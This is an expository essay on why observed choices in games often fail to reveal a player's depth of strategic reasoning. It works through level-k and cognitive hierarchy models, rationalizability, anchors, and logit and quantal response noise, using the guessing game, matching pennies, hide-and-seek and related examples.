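# Why observed play in games often fails to reveal how deeply a player reasons

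## Depth of reasoning and what it means to identify it from play

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each person's outcome depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Depth of reasoning is the number of steps of "they think that I think" that a player works through before choosing. Many people seem to stop after one or two. Reaching a Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in which every player does best given what the others do, can take many more steps, and in some games infinitely many. Economists have estimated depths of reasoning from laboratory play since the mid-1990s, and computer scientists have recently begun doing the same for language models.

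An experimenter sees only an action trace, the record of what a player did without the reasons. The experimenter must use it to infer latent variables, the unobserved things that shape behaviour: what the player wants, what they expect of others, how many steps of reasoning they take, and how often they make mistakes. Quite different combinations of these can produce the same trace. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) reports that strategy choices alone were not enough to clearly distinguish one depth from another, or players who reason in steps from players who do something else.

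### The guessing game

The standard illustration is a game from *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), played in a classroom by groups of 15 to 18 people. Each person wrote a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to *p* times the average of all the numbers won 20 Deutschmarks (about $13), and the others got nothing for that round. Everyone knew *p*, which was 2/3 in four sessions and 1/2 or 4/3 in the rest.

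When *p* = 2/3, a player with no idea what the others will do might expect them to average 50, in which case the best number to write down is about 33.3. But if the others reason the same way, the average will be 33.3 and the best number is 22.2. Another step gives 14.8. After *k* steps the number is 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which approaches zero, the only Nash equilibrium.

Utility is how much a player values each outcome. The prize represents utility here, though the money may not match what a player cares about. A best response is the action with the highest expected utility given a belief about what the others will do. The anchor, or level 0, is the naive behaviour from which the chain of best responses starts, in this case an average of 50. A level-1 player best-responds to the anchor, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and a level-*k* player to players of level *k* − 1.

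Level 0 need not describe any actual player. In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of the experiments, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2013) report that the estimated share of level-0 players is usually zero or small. They interpret level 0 as existing mainly in the minds of level-1 players, as their model of everyone else.

The arithmetic is slightly inexact because it ignores the effect of a player's own number on the average. With 15 players, if the other 14 average 50, the number that hits the target exactly is 32.6, not 33.3. Nagel saw no sign that her subjects tried to correct for this.

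In the first round with *p* = 2/3, the average guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the choices fell within the intervals Nagel drew around step 1 (30 to 37) and step 2 (20 to 25), with few in the gap between them. A statistical test rejected chance as the explanation for this bunching. Across all her sessions, only 6 to 10 percent of choices lay at step 3 or beyond. This is decent evidence that players were reasoning in something like these steps, though about half the guesses fell outside both intervals.

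The level assigned to an individual guess is a less reliable sign of how deeply the player can reason. Two thirds of 36.73 is about 24.5, so a player who could have reasoned all the way to zero, but who correctly predicted the others' guesses, would have written down a number that counts as step 2.

### Cognitive hierarchies and orders of rationality

A level-*k* player has an oddly uniform picture of other people: they all stop exactly one step short. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, loosened this. In a cognitive hierarchy, a step-*k* player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower steps, in proportion to how common they actually are. If *f*(*h*) is the share of step-*h* players in the population, a step-*k* player gives step *h* the weight

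*g*ₖ(*h*) = *f*(*h*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)]

for every *h* below *k*, and gives no weight to players who think as far as *k* or further. Camerer and colleagues assumed that *f* follows a Poisson distribution, which leaves a single number to estimate, the average number of steps. A value of about 1.5 fitted many games.

With that value, a step-2 player in the 2/3 game puts weight 0.4 on people who average 50 and weight 0.6 on people who guess 33.3. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7, whereas a level-2 player guesses 22.2. So "two steps of reasoning" means a different guess in each model, and 26.7 falls between Nagel's intervals. At the time of their survey, Crawford and colleagues knew of no study that had cleanly separated the two models by the decisions they predict.

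Unlike both models, order of rationality needs no anchor. A player of order 1 is rational, which means only that the player best-responds to some belief. A player of order 2 also believes that the others are rational, a player of order 3 also believes that the others believe this, and so on. These orders restrict behaviour through dominance. An action is dominant if it is best whatever the others do, and dominated if some alternative is better whatever the others do. Rational players avoid dominated actions. Players who believe that the others are rational also rule out the others' dominated actions, and may then find that more of their own actions are dominated.

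In the guessing game, the average cannot exceed 100, so the first guesses to cross out are those above 66.7. These guesses are only weakly dominated, meaning they never do better than a guess of 66.7 and sometimes do worse. If nobody guesses above 66.7, no guess above 44.4 makes sense, and the crossing-out continues in the same way.

| Steps or rounds | Level-*k* guess, anchor 50 | Highest guess left after this many rounds of crossing out |
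|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 29.6 |

The columns describe different kinds of thinking that are easy to confuse. A guess of 33.3 survives two rounds of crossing out, but a level-1 player who makes it has no view about whether the others are rational. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) states that any action a level-*k* player takes survives *k* rounds, but an action that survives *k* rounds need not be one a level-*k* player would take, because crossing out allows any starting belief about the others and level-*k* reasoning fixes one. Once this anchor is fixed, a level-*k* model selects a single path through the surviving actions, apart from ties, as *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) notes.

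The running example in *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020) shows more clearly how far level and order can differ. Two players each name a whole number, say from 1 to 10. A player scores 1 for naming the number exactly one below the other's, or for matching if the other names 1, and scores 0 otherwise. Let the anchor be 5, the average rounded down. A level-1 player then names 4. But 4 also survives six rounds of elimination, which remove 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 in turn. Someone who names 4 may therefore be a level-1 player who has never considered the opponent's rationality, or a player of order 6. Brandenburger and colleagues conclude that play reveals at best a *maximum* order of reasoning about rationality. They add that the levels researchers fit to guessing-game data carry no information about how those orders are distributed.

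A player can also reach the level-2 guess by partly different reasoning. Crawford and colleagues describe a player who crosses out dominated guesses once, treats the others' average as equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 66.7, and best-responds to that. This player expects an average of 33.3 and so guesses 22.2. For every *k*, *k* rounds of crossing out followed by a best response give the same guess as level *k* + 1. Nagel's data fit both rules, but later experiments with two-person guessing games, where the rules predict different guesses, favoured iterated best responses.

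### Mistakes

People also slip, press the wrong key or lose interest. The usual way to allow for this is logit response, in which a player chooses every action with some probability and better actions with more:

P(*a*) is proportional to exp(*λ* × expected utility of *a*)

The number *λ* is the precision. At *λ* = 0 the player picks at random, and as *λ* grows the player's choices approach an exact best response. Mistakes that lose little payoff are more common than those that lose a lot, which seems right.

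A level-*k* player with logit noise can be quite wrong about how others will choose. This distinguishes the model from quantal response equilibrium, a rival theory in which players also choose noisily but have correct beliefs about everyone else's choices, noise included.

The precision parameter *λ* also creates ambiguities. A player of any level with zero precision plays exactly like a level-0 player who picks at random, as Crawford and colleagues note about their own estimates. Because *λ* multiplies utility, doubling a player's utilities and halving *λ* leaves the player's behavior unchanged.

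### Identification and estimation

Together, these pieces describe a player by four latent parameters: a utility *u*, an anchor or belief about naive play *b*, a depth *k* and a precision *λ*. In a game *G*, these parameters imply a probability for every action *a*, written P_G(*a* | *u*, *b*, *k*, *λ*). The inference problem is to recover the parameters from these probabilities.

Two lists are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probabilities for all actions. Depth is identified if, among the lists the analyst assumes are possible, no two with different depths are observationally equivalent. So for the same game and the same players, depth can be identified if the analyst assumes that utility equals money, but not identified without that assumption.

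When depth is not identified, something may still be left to learn. Suppose P is the true distribution of a player's choices. The identified set for depth is

K(P) = { *k* : P_G(· | *u*, *b*, *k*, *λ*) = P for some admissible *u*, *b* and *λ* }

or in words, every depth that remains compatible with unlimited data of this kind. If the set has one member, the data settle the matter. If it contains every depth, play in this game is uninformative. Often it is something in between, such as "two or more".

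The identified set takes P as known, so more plays of the same game don't shrink it. They only reduce estimation error, the error in the experimenter's estimate of P. With 2,000 observations of a player, that error is typically about a tenth as large as with 20, and with enough observations it hardly matters. To shrink the identified set, the experimenter needs another game, another kind of evidence or another assumption.

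Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, state the requirement for the simplest case, in which the analyst knows the utility and the anchor and the player makes no errors. Each level *k* must choose a different action *a*(*k*), at least up to the greatest depth the experimenter hopes to detect. The guessing game with *p* = 2/3 and a large group meets this requirement, since levels 0 to 3 guess 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. The game fails with *p* = 1 because every level guesses 50, and Nagel left that version out of her sessions. It also fails with *p* = 2/3 when there are only two players. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so 0 can never lose, and Liu (2024), in *Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability*, shows that in a cognitive hierarchy every level from 1 up therefore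 chooses 0. If everyone in a two-player experiment chooses 0, the players could have any mixture of depths above 0.

Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient when the anchor is in doubt. A guess of 22.2 is level 2 from an anchor of 50, but level 1 from 33.3 and level 3 from 75. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) proves a much more general version. It keeps only the minimal restrictions on beliefs that level-*k* models share and allows any anchor. Under these assumptions, the actions possible at every level from 1 up are exactly those that are a best response to some belief. Liu and Ziegler describe this as essentially an impossibility result for experimentalists.

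Experimenters can collect evidence about the anchor instead of leaving it free. Nagel wanted to know whether people started their reasoning from 50 or from 100, the top of the range, where the crossing-out argument begins. Guesses cannot settle this when *p* = 1/2, because a guess of 25 could be two steps from 100 or one step from 50. When *p* = 2/3, the chain from 100 runs 66.7, 44.4, 29.6, 19.8 and does not include 33.3 or 22.2, the first two steps from 50. Guesses in those sessions did not bunch along the chain from 100, and Nagel concluded that 100 was not a plausible starting point for most people. The *p* = 4/3 sessions supported the same conclusion, because every step from 100 stays at 100 and so cannot explain bunching anywhere else.

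This supports 50 as the anchor for the group, but it is much weaker evidence that any one subject started from 50. Each of Nagel's subjects made one first-round guess in one game, and as Crawford and colleagues say of such designs, a single observation reveals very little about the rule a person was following.

### Safe or Risky

A much smaller game has all of these difficulties. A player chooses between Safe and Risky while an opponent chooses between L and R. Safe is worth 1 to the player whatever the opponent does. Risky is worth *v* if the opponent plays L and 0 if the opponent plays R. R is dominant for the opponent.

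Suppose the anchor is an opponent who plays L and R equally often. A level-1 player expects this opponent, so Risky is worth *v*/2 on average, and the player picks it only if *v* exceeds 2. A level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent, who will play the dominant R, so Risky is worth 0 and the player picks Safe however large *v* is. The same is true for levels 3 and above. More generally, a player who thinks L has probability *q* picks Risky only if *q* × *v* exceeds 1.

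Now suppose the player picks Safe. Each of the following would account for it.

| Why the player chose Safe | *v* | Depth | Belief in L | Expected utility of Risky | Chance of Safe at *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresaw that the opponent would play R | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| Did not value the risky prize enough | 1.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Thought a naive opponent unlikely to play L | 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 56% |
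| Meant to play Risky and slipped | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 38% |

The belief of 1/4 in the table is only an example. Any belief in L below 1/3 makes Safe the better choice when *v* = 3.

Repeated play helps rule out a slip. Suppose the player faces the same choice hundreds of times, against new opponents and without feedback, and picks Safe every time. This can't be a level-1 player with *v* = 3 and an even belief, because that player prefers Risky and would choose it more than half the time at any positive precision.

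Repeating the game any number of times would not rule out the other explanations, even if the player's choices varied and the experimenter could measure exactly how often. The level-2 player in the table picks Safe 73 percent of the time at precision *λ* = 1. Either level-1 player who prefers Safe would pick it with exactly the same probability at *λ* = 4. The level-1 player's gap in expected utility between Safe and Risky is a quarter as large and the precision is four times as great, so their product is the same. These players are therefore fully observationally equivalent.

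The experimenter cannot settle *v* by choosing the payments. Paying $1 for Safe and $3 for a successful Risky does not make *v* equal to 3, because someone who dislikes gambles may value $3 at less than twice the value of $1, and will pick Safe at level 1 for that reason alone. The same ambiguity arises when inferring a reward function (the utility attached to each step of a longer task) from behaviour.

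Even if the experimenter knows that *v* is 3, that the anchor is even and that the player makes no errors, a choice of Safe rules out only level 1, so the identified set is "two or more". This game cannot narrow the set further, because every level from 2 up expects R and so chooses Safe.

A player who consistently picks Risky reveals more. In a level-*k* model without errors, that player must be at level 1, whatever *v* and the anchor are, because everyone deeper expects R. The player's order of rationality must also be exactly 1, because a player who believed the opponent to be rational would expect R and pick Safe. But the inferred depth still depends on the choice of model. In a cognitive hierarchy with the earlier average of 1.5 steps, a step-2 player gives weight 0.4 to opponents who choose at random, and so thinks L has probability 0.2. If *v* is 6, Risky is worth 1.2 to that player,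 which is more than Safe.

An experimenter who holds everything about the player fixed can vary only the game, and changing the opponent's payoffs alone is enough to break some of these ties.

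## When different depths produce the same action

Part of the trouble in Safe or Risky was that the experimenter did not know how much the player valued the risky prize. Even if the experimenter knows every player's utilities exactly, depth can stay hidden because several levels may choose the same action, the anchor may be unknown, or errors may blur the differences between levels.

### Levels that share an action

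Zhang and Sarkar call a game level-*K* distinguishable when levels 0 to *K* all choose different actions. An experimenter who sees a player's action can then tell which of these depths produced it.

One game that fails is a negotiation game that other researchers had used to measure depth in language models. Two players divide a pool of items, say three books, two hats and a ball. In the original they take turns making offers, but Zhang and Sarkar simplify this to a single round in which each player claims a bundle. If the two claims fit within the pool, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise both get nothing. A player who values every item at least a little should claim everything the opponent leaves. If the pool is *q* and the anchor claims *s*, then

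*a*(0) = *s*

*a*(1) = *q* − *s*

*a*(2) = *q* − (*q* − *s*) = *s*

If level 0 claims two books and the ball, level 1 claims the other book and both hats, and level 2 claims two books and the ball again. Someone who claims two books and the ball may have given the opponent no thought, or may have reasoned two steps, or four. This pattern holds however much the players value each item and whichever bundle level 0 claims, unless level 0 claims the whole pool, in which case every reply earns nothing.

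If level 0 chose at random, the same problem would appear at higher levels. Level 1 would still make a definite claim, level 2 would claim the rest, and level 3 would make the same claim as level 1.

Matching pennies has a longer cycle. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Let the anchor be heads for both. Each entry in the table is the best response to the other player's entry one row up.

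| Level | Matcher | Mismatcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | Heads |
| 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Tails |
| 3 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | Heads | Heads |
| 5 | Heads | Tails |

The level-4 row is the same as the level-0 row, so the pattern repeats every four levels. A matcher who shows heads could be at level 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and seeing the same choice again won't narrow down the level. Having one person play both roles helps if their level stays the same, because each of levels 1 to 4 gives a different pair of choices, but level 5 gives the same pair as level 1.

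Group averages can be even more misleading. If levels 1 to 4 are equally common, half the matchers and half the mismatchers show heads. In the Nash equilibrium of matching pennies, each player also shows heads half the time, so the group would appear to be in equilibrium even though nobody is randomising.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Every player at level 1 or above therefore defects. For this reason, *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* applies levels to whole strategies for the repeated game and uses players' stated beliefs as well as their choices.

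In every game with finitely many actions, different depths of reasoning eventually produce the same action. Take a symmetric game with *m* actions, in which every action has a single best response. There are *m* + 1 levels from 0 to *m*, so at least two of them must choose the same action. If levels *j* and *k* do, then levels *j* + 1 and *k* + 1 are responding to the same action, so they also match, as do all the later pairs. The sequence therefore either settles on one action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or cycles. When the players have different roles, the argument applies to pairs of actions. In matching pennies, the sequence goes through all four possible pairs before it repeats.

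The number of actions is only an upper limit on how many levels a game can separate. Suppose guesses in the 2/3 game must be whole numbers and the group is large. There are 101 possible guesses, but the chain from 50 runs 33, 22, 15, 10, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1 and then stays at 1, because two thirds of 1 is closer to 1 than to 0. The game therefore separates levels 0 to 9 but no higher levels. Zhang and Sarkar's five-player game, Ring 11–20, separates the same ten levels with 20 numbers to choose from.

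The cycles depend on each player assuming that the other reasons exactly one step less. In a cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps and the same anchor of heads, a matcher plays heads at step 1 and tails at every later step, while a mismatcher plays tails from step 1 on. Deep thinkers are rare in this model, so one more step hardly changes what a player expects of the others, and the player's action stops changing. Depth is still no easier to infer, because every matcher from step 2 up plays tails.

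### An unknown starting point

In all these examples the experimenter knew the anchor. If the anchor is unknown, a guess of 22.2 in the 2/3 game could come from level 1, 2 or 3. Level 4 is impossible, because the anchor would have to be 112.5 and guesses can't exceed 100. The guess therefore sets only an upper limit on the player's depth. A guess of 0 doesn't set even that, because every level guesses 0 if the anchor is 0.

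An obvious remedy is to learn the anchor from one game and use it in another. Researchers have disputed whether this works, mostly over games of hide and seek. In experiments by Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller in the 1990s, one player hid a prize in one of four boxes labelled A, B, A, A and another player looked for it. Both players favoured the third box, the least conspicuous, although in equilibrium they would choose at random. Seekers favoured it even more than hiders did, so they won more often than equilibrium predicts.

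Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, describes how he and Nagore Iriberri explained this with a level-*k* model. Their anchor favoured the conspicuous boxes, the B and the two ends. A level-1 hider avoids those and picks the third box, a level-2 seeker looks there, and the model reproduces the observed pattern if enough players are at levels 2 and 3. However, they estimated the anchor and the shares of each level from the same choices. Two other anchors also reproduced the pattern and fitted slightly better, though they did poorly in tests for overfitting.

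Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, looked for a test that did not require them to guess the anchor. They showed people rows of four or eight boxes with one odd one out, such as "love" in a row with "hate", "detest" and "dislike". They used the same boxes in three games: a coordination game, in which both players won if they picked the same box; a discoordination game, in which both won if they picked different ones; and hide and seek. They reasoned that a naive player isn't thinking strategically, so naive behaviour should depend only on the boxes and the anchor should be the same in all three games.

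Their design turns coinciding levels into an advantage. In the coordination game, every level from 1 up picks whichever box is most popular at level 0. The experimenter therefore does not need to know anyone's depth, because the majority choice reveals the anchor. If that choice is the odd box, the level-*k* model makes these predictions for the other roles, leaving errors aside:

| Role | Levels (1 to 4) that pick the odd box |
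|---|---|
| Discoordinator | 2 and 4 |
| Hider | 3 and 4 |
| Seeker | 1 and 4 |

Every level picks the odd box in at least one of the three roles. If each role counts equally, people should therefore pick it at least a third of the time on average, whatever the mix of levels. The number of boxes shouldn't matter, whereas people choosing at random would pick the odd box a quarter of the time from four boxes and an eighth of the time from eight.

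In the experiment, 200 people played hide and seek and another 80 played the other two games, without feedback. In coordination games, most people chose the odd box for almost every row. Outside coordination games, people chose it far less often, and usually less often than the model predicts, even allowing for errors.

This result counts against the combined assumption that people reason in levels, that their anchor stays the same, and that the mix of levels is the same in every role. The last part is probably not the one that failed. In each of the three roles, two of the four levels pick the odd box, so a moderate shift in the mix would not lower the average much. More likely, either people were not reasoning in levels in all of these games, or their anchor changed with the game.

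Crawford accepts both. He argues that calling level 0 naive only means that it ignores the details of other people's incentives, and that even naive people can tell a game of coordination from a game of hiding. He adds that coordination games often prompt "team reasoning", in which each player picks the rule that would work best if everyone used it, without any chain of best responses. He also says that the general principles he and Iriberri used to choose the anchor, together with their estimated shares of each level, described early play in two other games resembling hide and seek, well in one and fairly well in the other. But he reports that two further tests of whether level-*k* models carry over between games found only limited success.

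His reply is reasonable, since hiding and coordinating feel different from the start. But it makes depth harder to measure. If people in coordination games are reasoning as a team, experimenters can't infer the anchor from their choices. And if the anchor changes from one kind of game to another, experimenters have to establish it again for each kind, often from the same choices they use to estimate depth.

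Players may also be unsure about each other's anchors. Murayama (2015) shows that a prediction can hold despite this uncertainty, for instance in games that players can solve completely by repeatedly eliminating dominated actions. But in these games all sufficiently deep players choose the same action, so we can learn little from a robust prediction about how deeply anyone reasoned.

### What depth means without an anchor

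The alternative is to ask what "level 2" still means once we stop relying on a particular anchor. Brandenburger and colleagues show that the label combines the number of steps connecting the player's beliefs to the anchor with the player's order of rationality, which is a separate matter.

Their undercutting game, in which a player scores by naming the number exactly one below the opponent's, shows the difference. Suppose the anchor is again 5 and a player is certain that the opponent expects 5. If the player also believes the opponent is rational, the player expects the opponent to name 4 and so names 3, as a level-2 player would. But a player can be certain of what the opponent expects and still doubt that the opponent will respond sensibly. Such a player might expect the opponent to name 9 and would then rationally name 8, which no level would choose from an anchor of 5.

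Brandenburger and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose every player's beliefs lead back to the anchor in some number of steps, and the only other assumption is that players have order of rationality *m*. The actions they might take are then exactly those that survive *m* rounds of crossing out, the same actions the analyst would have predicted without an anchor. Getting the sharp predictions of the level-*k* model also requires assuming that a player whose beliefs are *k* steps from the anchor has order of rationality *k*. This pairing is a little arbitrary, because some beliefs count as both one step and three steps from the anchor, and so have no unique order to go with them.

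Liu and Ziegler loosen the model in a different way. In their framework, a level-*k* player must believe only that the opponent is at some lower level, not that the opponent is exactly one level below. They show that players at every level from 1 up can then take any action that is a best response to some belief. Even a level-5 player can believe that the opponent is at level 0, and if the anchor is unspecified, a level-0 opponent might do anything.

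This changes what we can infer from a choice of Safe or Risky. Under the strict level-*k* model, only a level-1 player would consistently choose Risky. Under Liu and Ziegler's assumptions, a level-5 player may also choose Risky because they think the opponent is a naive player who plays L. The same reasoning applied to a single guess in the 2/3 game gives the following:

| What the analyst assumes | Levels compatible with a guess of 22.2 |
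|---|---|
| The anchor is 50 and players think the others are exactly one level below | 2 |
| The anchor could be anything and players think the others are exactly one level below | 1, 2 or 3 |
| The anchor could be anything and players think the others are somewhere below | Every level from 1 up |

Depth of reasoning can sometimes predict a player's action without any assumption about the anchor, the behavior from which reasoning starts. *Cursed Rationalizability* compares level-*k* reasoning with a theory in which players neglect the connection between what other people know and what they do. In one of its examples, a level-2 player takes one action under every possible anchor, and a "cursed" player who has reasoned to the same depth takes the other. An experimenter could therefore tell the two apart without knowing the anchor. This works only because each player responds to opponents who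 reason exactly one level below them.

### Precision that looks like depth

So far, every player above level 0 has chosen an exact best response. With logit noise, the choices of neighbouring levels overlap, and they overlap more as the precision *λ* falls.

In the undercutting game with an anchor of 5, a level-1 player aims for 4 and a level-2 player aims for 3. The intended number has an expected utility of 1 and every other number has 0, so the player names the intended number with probability e^*λ* / (e^*λ* + 9). The last column below shows roughly how many choices an experimenter who knows *λ* must observe before the evidence favours the player's true level over its neighbour by 20 to 1.

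| Precision *λ* | Chance of naming the intended number | Chance of naming the neighbouring level's number | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 0.6% | 1 |
| 1 | 23% | 8.5% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 11% | 9.9% | 2,900 |

Depth is still identified in every row, because enough data would distinguish the two levels. In practice, however, someone who makes 2,900 choices in the same game is unlikely to reason the same way throughout.

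An unknown *λ* causes a deeper problem. Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and pays 5 to a lone defector and 0 to the other player. A level-1 player, who expects the opponent to choose at random, gains an average of 1.5 by defecting rather than cooperating. A level-2 player, who expects the opponent to defect, gains only 1. At *λ* = 1, the level-1 player defects 82 percent of the time and the level-2 player 73 percent, so noise separates two levels that would both always defect under exact play. But a level-2 player with *λ* = 1.5 also defects 82 percent of the time, so the experimenter must know *λ* to tell the levels apart.

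In any game with two actions, if two levels agree on which action is better, some pair of precisions also makes their choices identical. This is harder with three or more actions, because a single *λ* has to reproduce several differences in expected utility.

Noise can also look like depth when choices are pooled across people. In Safe or Risky with *v* = 3 and an even anchor, a level-1 player with *λ* = 1 picks Safe 38 percent of the time. A group of only such players would produce the same totals as an error-free group in which 62 percent are at level 1 and 38 percent are deeper. If each person chooses only once, the two groups' data are identical. Having each person repeat the game does help here, since nobody in the error-free group would ever switch.

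Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, show how close the two ideas in the title are. In their model, players differ in precision, and each believes the others are less precise. In one version, the precision levels are 0, *γ*, 2*γ*, 3*γ* and so on. As in a cognitive hierarchy, players take account only of the levels below their own, in their true proportions.

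Players on rung 0 choose at random. Those on rung 1 respond with precision *γ* to opponents they believe are choosing at random, and those on rung 2 respond with precision 2*γ* to opponents they believe are a mixture of rungs 0 and 1. As *γ* grows, everyone above rung 0 gets closer to an exact best response. If the shares of players on the rungs follow a Poisson distribution, the group's choices in almost every finite game approach those of a cognitive hierarchy. An apparent extra step of thinking can therefore also be described as greater precision combined with a belief that everyone else is less precise.

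Rogers and his co-authors then had 74 students at Caltech and UCLA play 17 matrix games, once each. In most of the games, the precision-based and depth-based models fitted about equally well. In two of the exceptions, the precision-based models fitted better in one game and the depth-based models in the other.

One was a symmetric game with three actions, adapted from earlier work by Stahl and Wilson. Its row player's payoffs were:

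| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 59 | 51 |
| B | 91 | 27 | 51 |
| C | 51 | 43 | 53 |

B is the best response to a random opponent, A is the best response to B, and B is the best response to A. Levels therefore alternate between B and A and never reach C, the equilibrium action. Yet 63 percent of the students' choices were C. The best-fitting cognitive hierarchy model had an average of zero steps of reasoning, so in that model everyone chooses at random. Quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose noisily but have correct beliefs about each other, predicted 64 percent for C.

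The other exception was a version of matching pennies that listed one of each player's two actions twice. In the row player's role, 78 percent chose the action listed once. The cognitive hierarchy predicted 73 percent and quantal response equilibrium only 51 percent. Listing an action twice gives a noisy player an extra chance of picking it, but makes no difference to someone who best-responds exactly. Together, these games provide evidence for both depth and precision, but an experimenter who ran only one of them would have drawn a confident conclusion that the other contradicts.

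### Errors that can explain anything

In quantal response equilibrium, a random error with an average of zero is added to the expected payoff of each action, and the player picks the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows if the errors are independent draws from the bell-like extreme value distribution. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) examined what happens without this assumption about the errors.

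Their theorem covers every game with finitely many players and actions. As long as every action has some chance of occurring, any probabilities of play are a quantal response equilibrium under some error distributions. A good fit in a single game, however many times people play it, is therefore no evidence for the theory unless the analyst has restricted the errors beforehand.

The proof relies on players having correct beliefs about each other in equilibrium. The observed probabilities therefore determine what each player expects the others to do, and so the expected payoff of every action. The proof then only has to find errors, for one player at a time, that turn those payoffs into the observed choices.

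Suppose Safe is better than Risky by 1, yet the player picks Risky 90 percent of the time. This can happen if Safe's payoff has no error and Risky's has an error of +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1. The average error is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 13.5 = 0, as the theory requires. The +1.5 error puts Risky ahead by 0.5, so the player picks it nine times in ten.

Haile and his co-authors show that the trick works even when both actions have the same kind of error, provided the errors can be correlated. For example, Safe's error can be a number drawn evenly from −7.5 to 7.5. Risky's error is that number plus 1.5, with 15 subtracted if the sum is above 7.5. Each error taken alone is spread evenly over the same range. But Risky's error is 1.5 higher than Safe's nine times in ten and 13.5 lower the rest of the time, so the player's choices are the same as before.

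The theorem concerns players with correct beliefs, who have no depth to measure. But its construction requires only the expected payoffs, and Haile and colleagues note that it also works for one person deciding alone. It therefore also works for someone whose expected payoffs come from level-2 or level-7 beliefs. If errors are unrestricted, the identified set for depth contains every level from 1 up, even when the experimenter knows the utilities and the anchor.

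Haile and colleagues do not take their theorem as a refutation of quantal response equilibrium. They recommend testing it across related games, with assumptions about how the errors may change between them, because errors chosen to fit one game can easily fail to fit another. In the example above, if the experimenter raises the advantage of Safe from 1 to 2 and the errors stay the same, an error of +1.5 no longer outweighs that advantage, and the predicted share of Risky falls from 90 percent to zero.

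Others restrict the errors within a single game. Logit is a severe restriction because, with three actions, it has only one parameter, *λ*, to explain two probabilities. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005) is less restrictive. It does not specify an error distribution, and its main conditions are that an action becomes more likely when its expected payoff rises, and that of any two actions, the one with the higher expected payoff is more likely. The second condition excludes a player who picks the worse of two actions 90 percent of the time.

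Combined with level-*k* beliefs, the same condition restores some information about depth. In Safe or Risky with *v* = 3 and an even anchor, Risky is the better choice for a level-1 player and Safe for everyone deeper. A player who picks Risky more than half the time must be at level 1, and one who picks Safe more than half the time must be at level 2 or beyond, whatever the precision. The condition does not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is better at every level from 1 up.

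The condition is reasonable if the errors are slips or miscalculations. But Haile and colleagues point out that an error term can also stand for things the player cares about that the model leaves out. If the model omits a player's dislike of gambles, an experimenter who trusted the condition would wrongly classify a level-1 player who mostly chooses Safe as level 2 or deeper.

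## Limited ability or low expectations of others

Suppose an experimenter has dealt with all of these problems and knows that a player behaved at level 2. In the level-*k* model, the player stopped there because they expected a level-1 opponent. But someone who can't follow the reasoning past two steps would behave the same way, whatever they thought of the opponent.

Let *c* be the most steps a player can carry out in a given game, and let *b* now stand for the depth the player expects of the opponent. A player has no reason to go beyond *b* + 1 steps and is unable to go beyond *c*, so the observed level is

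*k* = min(*c*, *b* + 1)

All four players in this table behave at level 2. The last two columns show the level at which each would play if the experimenter could change one of the two limits.

| Own limit *c* | Expected depth *b* | Observed level | Level if *b* becomes 4 | Level if *c* becomes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

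An observed level of 2 therefore means that *c* is at least 2 and *b* is at least 1, and that *c* is exactly 2, *b* is exactly 1, or both. Whether *c* or *b* is the limit matters when the opponents change. In the 2/3 guessing game with an anchor of 50, all four players guess 22.2. If they then meet opponents they believe to be at level 4, the player in the last row guesses 6.6, while the first two still guess 22.2.

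### Changing the opponent or the stakes

The obvious way to separate the two limits is to change *b* and see whose play changes. Agranov and colleagues (2012) tried this in a guessing game. According to *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2024), the subjects played against economics graduate students from New York University, players who chose at random, or each other. A random opponent fixes *b* at 0, so anyone capable of one step should behave at level 1. The average number of steps changed with the opponent, which suggests that many of the subjects could reason further than they sometimes did.

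Average behavior can change even if some people do not react. *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* (Jin, 2018) cites repeated guessing games by Gill and Prowse in which only people with high scores on a cognitive test adjusted to their opponents' ability. The low scorers may have reached the limit of their reasoning ability. But a person may also fail to react because the description of the opponent did not change their expectations, in which case *b* stayed the same.

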